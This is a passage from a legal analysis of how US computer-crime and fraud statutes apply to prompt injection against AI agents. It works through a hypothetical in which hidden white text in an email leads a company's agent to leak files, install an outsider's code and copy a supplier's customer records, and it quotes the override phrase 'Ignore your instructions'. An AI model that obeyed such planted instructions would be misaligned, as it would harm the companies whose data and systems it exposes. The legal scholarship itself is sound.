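The Comet decision is the main reason for hesitation. Amazon also sued under the California statute, and argued that the statute defined access more broadly. The Ninth Circuit conceded that this might be correct, but held that the two claims must "rise and fall together" because the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that was the user. The judges didn't explain why the instructions from Perplexity's servers hadn't helped cause the Assistant's visits to Amazon. Perhaps they thought a company doesn't cause what its customer has asked for. If so, the ruling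 doesn't affect S's claim against A, because only A asked for S's customer records.

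## Authorization: whether an agent with valid credentials can intrude

Entering a computer violates section 1030(a)(2) only if the person who enters lacks permission. Even if a court accepts that A accessed S's ordering system through D's agent, A can still argue that S had issued the login and that the system accepted it as S intended.

The statute describes two ways of lacking permission. The first is acting "without authorization", which Congress left undefined. The Ninth Circuit gives the phrase its ordinary meaning of entering a protected computer without permission, and did so again in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022). A stranger who breaks into D's server acts without authorization. The second applies to someone who "exceeds authorized access", which Congress defined as entering a computer with authorization and then using that access to obtain or alter information that "the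 accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". An employee of D who uses an ordinary account to get into the locked payroll files exceeds authorized access.

### The sergeant and the licence plate

The Supreme Court interpreted that definition in Van Buren v. United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) sets out the facts. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, searched a law enforcement database for licence-plate information in return for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by searching for a forbidden purpose.

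Appeals courts had disagreed about that theory for years. Where courts accepted it, breaking a website's terms of service could be a federal crime. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warned that researchers who tested a system in a way its terms forbade might be liable, and that the risk depended on which court heard the case.

The Supreme Court rejected the theory by six votes to three. The decision depended largely on the word "so" in "entitled so to obtain". The government took it to mean "in that particular manner or circumstance", which would have made the statute cover every rule about purpose. The majority took it to mean "by using a computer that one may use". Under that reading, a person who may open Folder Y doesn't exceed their access by opening it, whatever their reason, but they do if they take information from Folder X, which is off limits to them.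 The sergeant was allowed into the database, so he had not committed this offence, however bad his motive.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that a right to use someone else's property always depends on the circumstances. A person who may enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering for another, and he saw no reason to treat computers differently. The copying from S, which is a hard case under the majority's approach, would be easy under his because S let D in only to place orders.

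The majority described its reading as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it. Under this reading, Kerr (2021) explains in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, "without authorization" applies to outside hackers, who have no permission, and "exceeds authorized access" applies to inside hackers, who have some permission but enter an area it doesn't cover. Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, had urged the Court to read the statute narrowly.

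### What counts as a gate

In footnote 8 of its opinion, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can close one too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire on a work computer. If the employer's rule is that the computer is for business only, the employee doesn't violate the CFAA. But if the employer has banned staff from opening the games folder at all, an employee who opens it might, even if the folder has no password. The Research Service adds that other passages in the opinion weigh against the view that a policy alone can close a gate, because they describe the offence as a kind of hacking.

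The next footnote links gates to authentication, the process of checking a user's credentials. Kerr prefers this test, which he had proposed some years earlier. The Ninth Circuit leaned the same way in *hiQ*. A data company, hiQ, was copying LinkedIn members' public profiles, and LinkedIn sent it a letter telling it to stop. The judges distinguished computers that are open to everyone, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. They thought public profiles belonged in the first group, where "without authorization" doesn't really apply. The case was at an early stage, and the court held only that hiQ had raised serious questions.

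D's file store, D's server and S's ordering system all require a login, so each has a gate under any of these views. The dispute about the hijacked agent is over who the gate was open to.

### The gap argument

Khanna's argument that the CFAA doesn't cover planted instructions relies on a strict reading of Van Buren. It runs as follows:

1. The agent holds proper credentials, so it passes through every gate legitimately.
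2. The attacker passes through no gate, because he only puts instructions in his own content, which the agent was already allowed to read.
3. Liability requires someone to pass through a closed gate.

The attack therefore succeeds without anyone exceeding their authorized access.

The third premise is a fair account of Van Buren. The first is loosely worded, because an agent is software, which the Ninth Circuit has called "a tool, not a person", and a tool doesn't hold permissions. Saying that D's agent may enter S's system means that D may enter it and uses the agent to do so. The second premise is true of A's own computer, but under the inducement cases the law has several ways of treating A as the person who accessed S's system.

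Even if both premises are true, the argument combines one party's permission with another party's entry. The definition refers to what "the accesser" is entitled to obtain. If A is the accesser, a court must ask what S allowed A to do, and S has never heard of A. If D is the accesser, D's permission may well be valid, but then the case against A depends on § 2(b), the provision on causing someone else to commit an act.

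The gap argument is most persuasive on this last point. A prosecutor would say that copying S's records would have been an offence if A had done it in person. A would answer that he caused an entry by D's software with D's permission, which is lawful, so there was no offence for him to cause. The case of the nurse who unknowingly gives a patient poison is different, because the hospital's permission could not make the killing lawful, whereas permission does make entering a computer lawful.

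The facts of Van Buren also help A somewhat. The sergeant ran the search because somebody paid him to, and his access was still authorized. If an insider who knowingly fetches data for an outsider commits no offence under this section, it seems odd that tricking the insider should produce one. However, the Court decided only the sergeant's guilt, and he chose to run the search, using a login the police had issued to him, whereas nobody at D chose to copy S's records. Whether that difference is enough to distinguish the case depends on how D's permission extends to whoever, or whatever, is using D's login.

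### Borrowed keys and stolen passwords

A working password does not by itself make access authorized. If it did, a thief who typed in a stolen password would be authorized. Section 1030(a)(6) of the CFAA bans trafficking in passwords "through which a computer may be accessed without authorization", so Congress evidently thought that someone could use a valid password and still lack authorization.

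*AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026), a post published by Reason while the Comet appeal was pending, applies an agency test to shared passwords. Someone who gets a password from the account holder is authorized only while acting as the account holder's agent in the legal sense, meaning on the account holder's behalf. Kerr once gave his assistant the password to a Gmail account so that she could collect his students' assignments. While she did that, she legally counted as Kerr. If she had used the password for her own ends, she would have been in the same position as someone who had guessed or stolen it.

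He contrasts this with the case of a man named Rich, who paid an employee of one of LendingTree's customers for a password and used it to enter LendingTree's website. Rich was neither a customer nor acting for one. From LendingTree's point of view, buying the password was no different from stealing it, and his access was unauthorized.

Under this test, D's permission covers the agent in the running example while it places D's orders. When the agent copies S's customer records on A's instructions, it is acting for A, who is in much the same position as Rich. D's permission never covered an entry made for A, so the entry A caused was unauthorized, which answers the point about § 2(b). Kerr did not discuss this case. He was writing about people who share passwords and about shopping agents that do what the user wants, but extending his test to this case is a short step.

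A's lawyer would object that the test makes purpose relevant again after Van Buren had ruled it out. Kerr's analogy from land law shows the risk. In Douglas v. Humble Oil, a business owner gave an employee the key to his house to feed the pets. The employee later went in for another reason, and the court held that this was trespass. If the house were a police database and the key a login, the facts would be close to those of Van Buren, where the result was the opposite.

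The two can be reconciled by asking who held the permission. The police gave the sergeant access in his own right, so his reasons for using it were irrelevant. The employee with the key had only the owner's permission, passed on for one task. D's agent is more like the employee, because S issued the login to D and D passed it to the software. The argument would be weaker if S had issued the agent a separate account, as companies may increasingly do. A court that regards the agent as a tool could still say that the account belonged to D, but A could more plausibly compare the agent to the sergeant.

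The agency test helps to separate two kinds of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people. If A tricks a clerk at D into revealing the password and then logs in himself, he is using a stolen password, and the gap argument does not help him. If A instead tricks the clerk into logging in and sending the records, the clerk has permission and intends to use it for D. The case against A is therefore somewhat weaker than with a hijacked agent, which nobody at D told to enter S's system.

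### Text that works as a way in

SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, is a difficult case for the gap argument. The website's program holds the database credentials and retrieves the data, while the attacker only sends text to a form that accepts text. Yet Kerr's 2016 article *Norms of Computer Trespass* calls the technique "unauthorized and illegal", and Khanna quotes him with approval. If Van Buren is read to excuse the sender of planted instructions, it would seem to excuse this attacker as well.

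The comparison with SQL injection isn't exact. Someone who uses SQL injection connects to the victim's server, whereas a person who plants instructions on his own web page may wait for an agent to read them. A is in between, since his email does reach D's mail system. Also, a form field for a name isn't meant to receive database commands, but an agent is meant to read ordinary language, including requests in emails.

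The Second Circuit considered a similar problem in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a student who had released a worm onto the early internet in 1988, argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access. His university accounts entitled him to send email to other computers on the network and to look up information about their users. The worm spread partly through the programs for those two tasks, and it also guessed passwords. The court upheld his conviction for access without authorization. It wrote that Morris had not used either program "in any way related to their intended function" but had found holes in them that gave him a special route into other machines.

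The court also held that, under the law of the time, prosecutors had to prove that Morris intended the unauthorized access, but not that he intended the damage. Morris had tried to make the worm spread quietly, but he underestimated how often it would copy itself. Computers crashed at universities and military sites, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Congress has since rewritten the provision the court interpreted.

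The intended-function test works well for the running example. D's agent reads mail to summarise it for an employee, and following senders' instructions is not part of that job. When researchers showed that Microsoft's, Superhuman's and Snowflake's products would follow such instructions, the companies treated this as a flaw and fixed it, which is good evidence of the products' intended function. A's use of hidden text suggests that he also knew the agent was not meant to follow his instructions. The test is less useful when an agent is meant to act on what outsiders write. A customer service agent may handle refund requests by email, and a coding agent follows setup notes written by strangers. In such cases D would have to show where the agent's intended function ended.

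The court decided Morris thirty years before Van Buren and did not discuss gates. But the two decisions are compatible if exploiting a hole in a program counts as getting around a closed gate. Kerr's account of computer trespass allows this reading. He distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps", and thinks that the line between them depends on shared social views about privacy as well as on technology. Few people would think that a company that accepts email from anyone also permits every sender to read its files.

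### Gates inside a language model

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that the restrictions on what a generative AI system will produce are a code-based barrier, and that a user who deliberately gets past them with a crafted prompt gains access without authorization. The paper compares prompt injection to SQL injection, since both make a system do something that its code normally prevents. It also counts the model's answer as information "obtained" from a computer, even if the model composed it on the spot. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, instead classes the offence as exceeding authorization, because the attacker reaches parts of the AI that its developers did not open to users.

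Those portions are difficult to identify in a language model. The Supreme Court's examples of areas in a computer were files, folders and databases, and a language model contains nothing similar. It processes permitted and forbidden requests with the same set of numbers, and it has no separate compartment for forbidden answers. Kilovaty acknowledges that courts would also have to decide how good a model's restrictions must be before they count as a real barrier. The uncertainty worries people who test AI systems for a living. Albert and colleagues begin their paper by noting that twenty-three AI experts called for legal protection for good-faith testing, partly because nobody knew how the CFAA applied to systems like ChatGPT.

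*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view. It says that calling it hacking to persuade a model to answer a question its developer wanted it to refuse seems a stretch, because no password is stolen and no code is broken. It adds that using a model's output to hack a different site might well violate the CFAA, but the violation would be the hacking, not the use of the AI.

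That distinction removes most of the difficulty from the running example. Kilovaty was writing mainly about users who want a model to produce dangerous text, such as malicious code. A wants D's files and S's customer records, which are stored in ordinary folders and databases behind logins. A court can treat those logins as the gate without deciding whether a model has areas. Even if the model's training to ignore strangers' instructions is only a speed bump, A still obtains information from behind D's password.

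### Hostile messages through an ordinary channel

In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered attacks that arrived as messages the sender was allowed to send. WhatsApp sued NSO, the Israeli company behind Pegasus, a spyware product for governments, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's service to send malware to about 1,400 phones and other devices. NSO's clients sent the malware over WhatsApp's servers using a modified version of the WhatsApp application that NSO had built.

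The judge had ruled earlier that NSO did not act without authorization merely by sending the messages, because every WhatsApp user may send messages. It made no difference that these contained spyware. WhatsApp therefore had to show that NSO had exceeded its authorization, and in December 2024 the judge decided without a trial on the point that NSO had done so. Before Pegasus was installed on a phone, the modified application exchanged signals with the phone and received details of its operating system and memory through WhatsApp's servers. An ordinary user could not have obtained these details. After WhatsApp fixed the original weakness, NSO redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection, and the judge took this as proof of intent.

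The reasoning helps a prosecutor answer A's claim that he only sent an email. A may send D email, just as NSO could send WhatsApp messages, but permission to send a message doesn't include permission to use it to extract information. The facts are less helpful, because NSO used software it had built itself, and the information came back to that software. A used ordinary email, and D's own agent took every step after that.

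The judge also left open a question that could matter to A. NSO argued that people exceed their authorized access only if they take information from the same computer they were allowed to enter, because the definition refers to information in "the computer". WhatsApp pointed to the words "any protected computer" in section 1030(a)(2) itself. The judge didn't have to choose, since some of the information had passed through WhatsApp's servers. If NSO's reading is right, A's permission to use D's mail system would be a weak basis for a charge about files stored on another machine. The prosecutor could instead argue that A had no authorization to enter that machine.

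NSO has appealed the finding of liability, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). It was still filing briefs in August 2026 (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026).

### A presumption in favour of the user's agent

Companies that make AI agents want a rule that protects agents doing legitimate work, and *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary published after the Comet decision, proposes one. The Ninth Circuit's result depended partly on Comet running on the user's own computer, but Wu points out that more and more agents run on their providers' servers. Under Wu's rule, if an agent was carrying out the user's task, courts would presume that its provider had the same right to enter as the user. A platform could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular access served the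 provider's own ends, for example if the provider used a customer's session to gather data for another product.

Wu bases this on agency law, in which delegated authority covers only the task and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. He also cites Van Buren, arguing that a user who may enter a website shouldn't lose that right by choosing a tool the website's owner dislikes, since the owner objects only to how the user enters and the user's credentials are still valid.

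Wu doesn't discuss hijacking by a third party, and his exception doesn't cover it. When D's agent copies S's customer records, it serves neither D nor V. If only the provider's self-interest can defeat the presumption, S could not defeat it and the copying would count as authorized, which can't be the intended result. The better reading is that the presumption never arises, because it applies to an agent executing its user's task, and this agent is executing A's. Wu's question about the errand leads to the same conclusion as Kerr's agency test.

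A court would have to apply the test to each access separately. In one session, the agent may open D's mailbox for the employee and S's customer records for A, and the planted instructions shouldn't make opening the mailbox unlawful. S will find it hard to prove by itself whose instructions the agent was following, because its logs record D's login each time and D or V holds the evidence of what the agent was told to do. Wu accepts that the platform never sees the user's instruction, but expects that it could get the evidence through document disclosure in a lawsuit.

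The loss of D's authorization also doesn't make V an intruder, since V didn't choose the errand and gained nothing from it. Any rule for hijacked agents therefore has to identify the hijacker as the person who lacked permission. Khanna's proposed amendment doesn't do this. He would extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases in which someone compels an authorized system to act outside its user's approved objectives. That describes what happened to D's agent, but it doesn't identify A as the person who exceeded authorized access, and a hostile reader could apply it to D.

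### D's permission and S's permission

For the theft of D's own files, only D's permission matters. D allowed the agent to read everything in the file store and allowed A to send email. If authorization depends on the login, the agent was authorized to read the files, and sending them out was a misuse of information that the CFAA doesn't reach after Van Buren. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who may see business records for billing and takes them to sell to a competitor, which doesn't violate this section. If authorization instead depends on the person directing the entry, the entry was unauthorized, because A had no permission to enter the file store. The second answer seems better because it treats A like someone who uses SQL injection or a bought password, though a judge who resolves doubts in the defendant's favour could choose the first. A prosecutor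 who feared that outcome might turn to the federal wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to take property by deceit over the internet and doesn't depend on authorization.

The code on D's server is a simpler case. D allowed the agent to run commands, so A could argue that installing the code did not bypass a closed gate. Section 1030(a)(2) also requires obtaining information, and the installation obtained none. But once A uses the code to connect to the server and look around, he is an ordinary outside hacker, much like Morris, because he has no account from D and enters the machine by a special route.

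The copying from S involves a second owner. D could let the agent use D's login, but D couldn't give A any rights over S's computers, and S gave A none. A therefore lacked authorization even if S had carelessly left its customer records open to every buyer who logged in.

Whether D exceeded its permission is a separate question that depends on how S had set up its system. If D's login was supposed to open only D's own orders, and the agent found a way into other customers' accounts, it entered an area that was closed to D. According to the law firm Proskauer, Justice Department policy still allows charges against someone who may use only their own account on a shared service and enters another person's. If the login did open the customer records, and only a clause in the contract said "for orders only", D probably stayed within its permission, because that clause limits purpose, as the police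 department's rule did. Wu notes that the Third Circuit, in NRA Group v. Durenleau (2025), declined to extend the CFAA to breaches of computer-use policies, partly because contract law and other civil claims already offer a remedy.

Even where the area was closed to D, the offence requires intentional access. The court in Morris quoted the Senate committee that chose the word "intentional" in 1986 to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" entry. This requirement protects D unless someone at D knew what the agent was doing.

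## Sending a command and causing damage

A's arguments about access and authorization help him less under section 1030(a)(5)(A) of the CFAA. It applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Here "without authorization" describes the damage. A prosecutor must prove that A meant to damage D's server and had no permission to do so, but not that he entered the server or bypassed an access restriction. Two neighbouring offences, one of them for reckless damage, do require unauthorized access.

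Prosecutors already use the provision against people who send malicious emails. *United States v. Umeti* (Agee, 2026), a Fourth Circuit opinion, describes how Ebuka Umeti and two others emailed malware to company employees while posing as well-known businesses, including one company's suppliers. When an employee opened the attachment, the malware installed itself, evaded the antivirus software and gave the men information they used to steal money. A jury convicted Umeti under section 1030(a)(5)(A) and on other charges, and the Fourth Circuit left the convictions in place. The employees had opened the attachments themselves, but this was not an issue in the appeal.

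Albert and colleagues apply their argument about the duped user to this offence too, since the user is arguably the one who transmits the planted instructions. The argument is weak for an email, which A sends himself, and not much stronger for a web page that an agent fetches, because the offence covers anyone who causes a transmission. Albert and colleagues themselves cite In re Intuit Privacy Litigation, a 2001 decision in which the court treated placing a cookie (a small tracking file) on someone's computer as knowingly causing a transmission.

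### Is an English sentence a command?

A wrote a few sentences of English, which are less plainly a program than malware is. The broadest definition of what the statute's list covers comes from *United States v. Singla* (N.D. Ga. 2023), an order in a hospital hacking case. As Albert and colleagues quote it, the list covers "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". Vikas Singla, a cybersecurity executive, had disabled more than 200 hospital phones. According to Dark Reading's *Inside Job*, he also sent a command that made more than 200 printers print "WE OWN YOU". The command was the print job, and those words were only the text to be printed. An AI agent can treat a sentence as the command itself, so A's text meets the *Singla* definition.

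Posner (2006) was more cautious in *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin*, a civil claim against a departing employee. Before returning his work laptop, Jacob Citrin allegedly deleted its files and ran a program that wrote over them so that nobody could recover them. Citrin argued that erasing a file isn't a "transmission". Posner accepted that pressing the delete key transmits a command, but thought that counting any typing on a keyboard might stretch a criminal statute too far. He decided that loading the erasure program did count, whether it came from the internet or a disk. *Deleting data violates law* (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2006) reports that it made no difference whether the person was at the computer or far away. Posner's doubt about typing doesn't help A much, because A sent his text to D's computers over the internet.

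A 2008 hearing in MBTA v. Anderson, which Albert and colleagues describe, could also help A. The Massachusetts transit authority had sued MIT students who planned to explain at a hacker conference how to ride the subway for free. It claimed that the talk would transmit "information" capable of damaging its computers. The judge thought this reading of the statute was probably wrong. He pointed out that "information" appears beside the more technical words "program", "code" and "command", and suggested that it meant something of the same kind. The case settled before he wrote an opinion.

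The students' lawyers also argued that the authority's reading conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Albert and colleagues think an attacker could make the same argument about a plain-language prompt, and they doubt that a claim based on a sentence like "Ignore your instructions" would survive constitutional review. But they also cite Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), in which the Second Circuit distinguished instructions meant to be followed mechanically from those that offer information or advice.

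That distinction works against A. The students spoke to people, who would have had to decide whether to misuse what they heard, but A addressed his text to software and coloured it white so that no person would read it. A court could convict him without deciding that every English prompt is a command or putting anyone who writes about prompt injection at legal risk.

A prosecutor may not need to rely on the English text. To install A's code, D's agent has to issue an ordinary computer command and fetch a program, as the coding editors did in Liu and colleagues' tests. The command and the program are both on the statute's list, even if the list is read as narrowly as possible. If A caused the agent's actions, he also caused those transmissions.

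### Why copying is not damage

The statute defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program ...". Security specialists usually aim to protect confidentiality as well as integrity and availability, but Congress left confidentiality out of the definition. A thief who copies a customer list breaches its confidentiality, but the owner still has the same list and can use it as before.

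Courts have mostly held that copying or disclosing data without changing it is not damage. In Garelli Wong v. Nichols (2008), an employee of a recruitment agency copied confidential information before leaving. The court held that copying alone was not damage, because impairing integrity required "some diminution in the completeness or usability" of data. Two years later, a Wisconsin court wrote that seemingly every court in its circuit to consider the question had held that disclosure alone was not damage. In an older case, Shurgard v. Safeguard (2000), a federal court in Washington State found that taking trade secrets had impaired the data's integrity even though the data had not changed. That reading has been harder to defend since Van Buren, where the Supreme Court gave the corruption of files as its example of the harm the definition is meant to cover.

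Deleting files is a clear case of damage, especially if the owner has no copies, as in Citrin. Making a system harder to use is also a clear case. In Pulte Homes, the case about a union's email campaign, the Sixth Circuit held that a transmission causes damage if it "weakens a sound computer system" or reduces the owner's ability to use it. In United States v. Mitra, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who interfered with a city's emergency radio system by sending it data. Khanna lists planted commands to delete backups, which would easily fit the offence if an agent carried them out.

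In the running example, the installation of A's code on D's server fits this offense best. The server had run only software D chose, and it now also runs a program that lets a stranger in, which weakens a sound system in the Sixth Circuit's sense. A might reply that his code changed none of D's files and slowed nothing down. Umeti similarly argued at trial that prosecutors had not proved damage to the computer. The trial judge rejected that argument, and Umeti did not raise it on appeal, so the Fourth Circuit did not rule on it. Damage would be easier to prove if the code had disabled D's antivirus software or altered the server's logs.

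Sending D's files to A is hard to call damage, because D still has every file intact. The same is true of copying S's customer records, which leaves S's ordering system working as before. A prosecutor could argue instead that the agent is the damaged system, since it stopped doing its user's work and did A's. Albert and colleagues think such a claim is more likely to succeed if an injection has lasting effects or changes how the system behaves for other users. A's email affects only one session. The argument would be stronger if the email had made the agent store A's instructions in its memory and follow them again the next morning.

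### Loss and the $5,000 threshold

Under the CFAA, damage is harm to data or a computer, while loss is what the victim spends or forgoes as a result. Loss covers any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system. It also covers lost revenue and similar harm, but only if an interruption of service caused it.

The maximum prison term for a first offence under section 1030(a)(5)(A) rises from one year to ten if the offence causes at least $5,000 of loss, the same amount a victim usually needs in order to sue. Another aggravating fact, such as a physical injury, can also raise the one-year maximum.

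Suppose S discovers the copying and adds up what it has cost. The figures here are invented.

| Cost to S | Amount | Counts as loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investigator traces the intrusion (12 hours at $300) | $3,600 | Yes, in most appeals courts that have ruled |
| S's engineers check whether any records were altered (20 hours at $80) | $1,600 | Yes, on the same view |
| S's engineers shut off D's login and issue a new one (5 hours at $80) | $400 | Yes |
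| Consultant finds out whether a competitor is using the list | $6,000 | No |
| Orders lost from customers who leave | $40,000 | No, because the ordering system never stopped |

S is $51,600 worse off, but only $5,600 of that counts toward the threshold. If a judge thought the investigator had spent three hours too many, the amount that counts would fall below the threshold.

The investigator's bill is also the item courts disagree about most. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court said that the definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms". Some trial courts concluded that a victim can't count the cost of an investigation unless the intruder harmed data or a system. On that view, S might recover nothing, since A harmed neither.

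The Tenth Circuit's *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen* (2026) rejected this reading. A rival pest-control company, Aptive, gave a man $2,000 and a pair of sneakers to join Moxie and hand over his login. Aptive's sales president then used the login to copy Moxie's sales records. The trial judge dismissed the CFAA claim because Moxie had not alleged any technological harm. The appeals court reinstated it, noting that most CFAA offences don't require damage to a computer. It held that a victim can count the cost of identifying the intruder or working out how they got in, but not the cost of investigating how a competitor used the data. S's position is very similar, because A also copied business records through somebody else's valid login.

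McCarthy (2026), in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, objects that the $5,000 threshold now means very little, because any company with a lawyer and an incident-response firm can quickly spend that much. He mentions a New Jersey case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer met the threshold with 25 hours of his own time. He worries most that large platforms will use the rule against harmless plug-ins and critical researchers. That is a good reason for courts to be strict about what counts as an offence, but a weaker reason to refuse S the cost of investigating a real theft.

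Even where investigation costs count, the victim has to give a figure for them. In Umeti's case, a company representative described a three-month clean-up that included new software, two new laptops and a call to every customer, but never said what it cost. Agee held that any amount would be "pure guesswork". Prosecutors also pointed to about $1.7 million that had gone to the wrong banks, but the court treated this as lost revenue, which counts only when service has been interrupted. The ruling capped Umeti's sentence for the damage offence at one year, and the case went back for resentencing.

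A charge under section 1030(a)(5)(A) requires damage, not just loss. If D spends $50,000 finding out which files A received, D has a large loss, but D's files are undamaged.

### Tricking a machine

Before AI agents were in common use, lawyers were asking whether deceiving a computer could count as hacking it. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) is about machine-learning systems that recognise images and sounds, which an attacker can fool with changes people barely notice. In one hypothetical case, an abusive man buys a television advertisement containing a sound that means nothing to human listeners but makes his former partner's voice assistant post her location online. In another, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs, and someone is hurt.

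They thought the CFAA might cover both cases. The sound could be a "command" sent to the woman's device, and the altered sign could transmit "information" to the car. But they found the opposing case about equally strong. The man used voice control, which the device was built to accept, and it seemed a stretch to treat paint on a sign like an attack on a server. They also cited United States v. Kane, in which a gambler found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a video poker machine declare him the winner. The court refused to apply the CFAA because he had not bypassed any security.

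Calo and colleagues concluded that the law was unclear, and they worried that a broad reading would cover too much. If a defaced stop sign counts as a transmission, make-up that defeats a facial recognition camera might count as one too. They wanted Congress to narrow prosecutors' discretion and protect researchers who test AI systems. They also wanted companies to have stronger incentives to make their systems hard to trick.

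Their doubts about transmission mostly don't apply when the attacker sends text to an AI agent. A's words reach D as data over a network, and the agent turns them into commands, so the question of whether a painted sign transmits anything doesn't arise. The objection about authorized channels is stronger, because D did want its agent to read email, just as the woman wanted her assistant to listen. But section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers damage caused without authorization, and permission to send D an email doesn't include permission to put malware on its server.

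The paper is less convincing on damage. It assumes that physical harm to the woman would satisfy the damage requirement, but the statute defines damage in terms of data and computer systems. An injury can increase the sentence for an offence that involved such damage, but it can't replace the damage. The assistant disclosed her location, which is a loss of confidentiality, like sending D's files. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) is therefore a good basis for charging someone who tricks an agent into installing malware, but a poor one for charging someone who tricks it into revealing information.

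### Other charges for copied data

If section 1030(a)(2) fails because of *Van Buren* and section 1030(a)(5)(A) fails because copying isn't damage, a prosecutor needs another statute for D's files and S's records. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, lists several possibilities, including wire fraud, the Wiretap Act and the Economic Espionage Act, which covers trade secrets.

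Wire fraud is the most flexible charge, because A could not use the gap argument against it. The prosecutor must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate or foreign communications such as email. In Carpenter v. United States (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property, and S's customer list probably is too. Private messages with no commercial value are less likely to qualify.

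The deception is harder to prove. Courts require a material falsehood, meaning one capable of influencing the decision of the person or body it is addressed to. A's hidden text might contain only the order "send the files to this address", which is neither true nor false. If A wrote that the request comes from D's IT department, that is a lie, but no human read or believed it. A would argue that a program has no beliefs, and that feeding it text to make it malfunction is more like picking a lock than telling a lie.

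The Second Circuit drew a similar line in SEC v. Dorozhko (2009), a civil case about a trader accused of hacking into a company's unpublished earnings figures. The court thought that pretending to be someone else to get into a computer was plainly deceptive, but that exploiting a weakness in the code might be theft rather than deception. On that approach, a machine can be deceived, and A's guilt could depend on how he worded the planted text. Text that poses as a message from the user looks like impersonation, but text that works because it imitates the style of the model's own reasoning is harder to classify, since it is a kind of impersonation that also exploits a technical flaw.

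A prosecutor might do better to argue that A deceived the people at D. A disguised his message as ordinary mail and hid its real content from the employee, who would not otherwise have let the agent read it. That makes D the victim of the deception and the agent the means of carrying it out. The wire fraud statute punishes the scheme itself, so the prosecutor would not have to show that the employee read the email. Victims cannot sue under that statute, so some sue under the federal racketeering statute instead. Moxie did, but it lost that claim because it could not prove causation.

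The Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting electronic communications and lets victims sue. Courts generally require the interception to happen while a message is being transmitted, which excludes old emails and stored files, and therefore most of what A took. The result could change if the planted instructions told the agent to forward all of D's new mail. In United States v. Szymuszkiewicz (2010), the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had secretly set his supervisor's email program to send him a copy of each incoming message. A separate statute protects stored communications, but it requires unauthorized access, so the arguments about whose permission the agent was using would apply again.

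Trade-secret law fits copying much better, because it protects secrets. Both prosecutors and owners can use it. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others don't know it. In a civil case, the owner must also show that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully, for example through misrepresentation or electronic espionage. Hiding instructions in an email to obtain a company's files would probably count as wrongful acquisition. A criminal charge also requires that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed.

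These charges can be difficult to sustain. Foley & Lardner's *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail?* describes the case of Mr Zeng, whom the FBI arrested in 2015 on suspicion of stealing trade secrets from Machine Zone. After more than a year, prosecutors dropped the trade-secret allegations and kept a single charge under the CFAA's damage provision. Prosecutors could likewise pursue only the damage charge against A if they had good evidence about the code on D's server.

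For S, a civil trade-secret claim may be worth more than one under the CFAA. The Tenth Circuit held that Moxie could seek a reasonable royalty and a court order against further use, even though it could not prove that Aptive had profited from the data. But S would have to show that it had protected its customer records. If any buyer who logged in could see them, A would argue that they were never secret. D has a similar problem with its own files, because it gave access to an agent that anyone could email instructions to.

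## The attacker's intent

Every charge against A depends on what he intended, which could include up to four things: planting the text, having an agent obey it, getting into a particular computer, and causing damage. Someone who writes white text on a white background clearly planted it deliberately and wanted software to follow it. Whether he intended the entry or the damage is more open to argument, and the CFAA's offences differ in the intent they require for each. The table follows the statute's official text, published by GovInfo.

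| Offence in section 1030 | State of mind about entry | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed |
| (a)(4), computer fraud | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | No damage needed |
| (a)(5)(A), damage by transmission | No entry needed, but the sender must knowingly cause the transmission | Intent |
| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intent | Recklessness |
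| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intent | None, as long as damage and loss result |

None of these offences is defined in terms of getting an agent to obey. Whether A intended the agent to obey still matters, because he works through D's software, and under § 2(b) a prosecutor has to prove that he meant to cause the act.

Intent is separate from motive. Albert and colleagues quote United States v. Carlson (2006), in which an appeals court held that people act intentionally when the result was their "conscious objective". Courts generally don't also require a wish to do harm. Someone who breaks into a computer out of curiosity, or to warn its owner, still intends to break in.

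Intent is fairly easy to prove if A sent the email to D, because he wrote to one company and asked for that company's files. He may never have thought of the code on D's server as "damage", but if a court decides that installing a stranger's program there is damage, A intended that damage.

### A trap with no victim in mind

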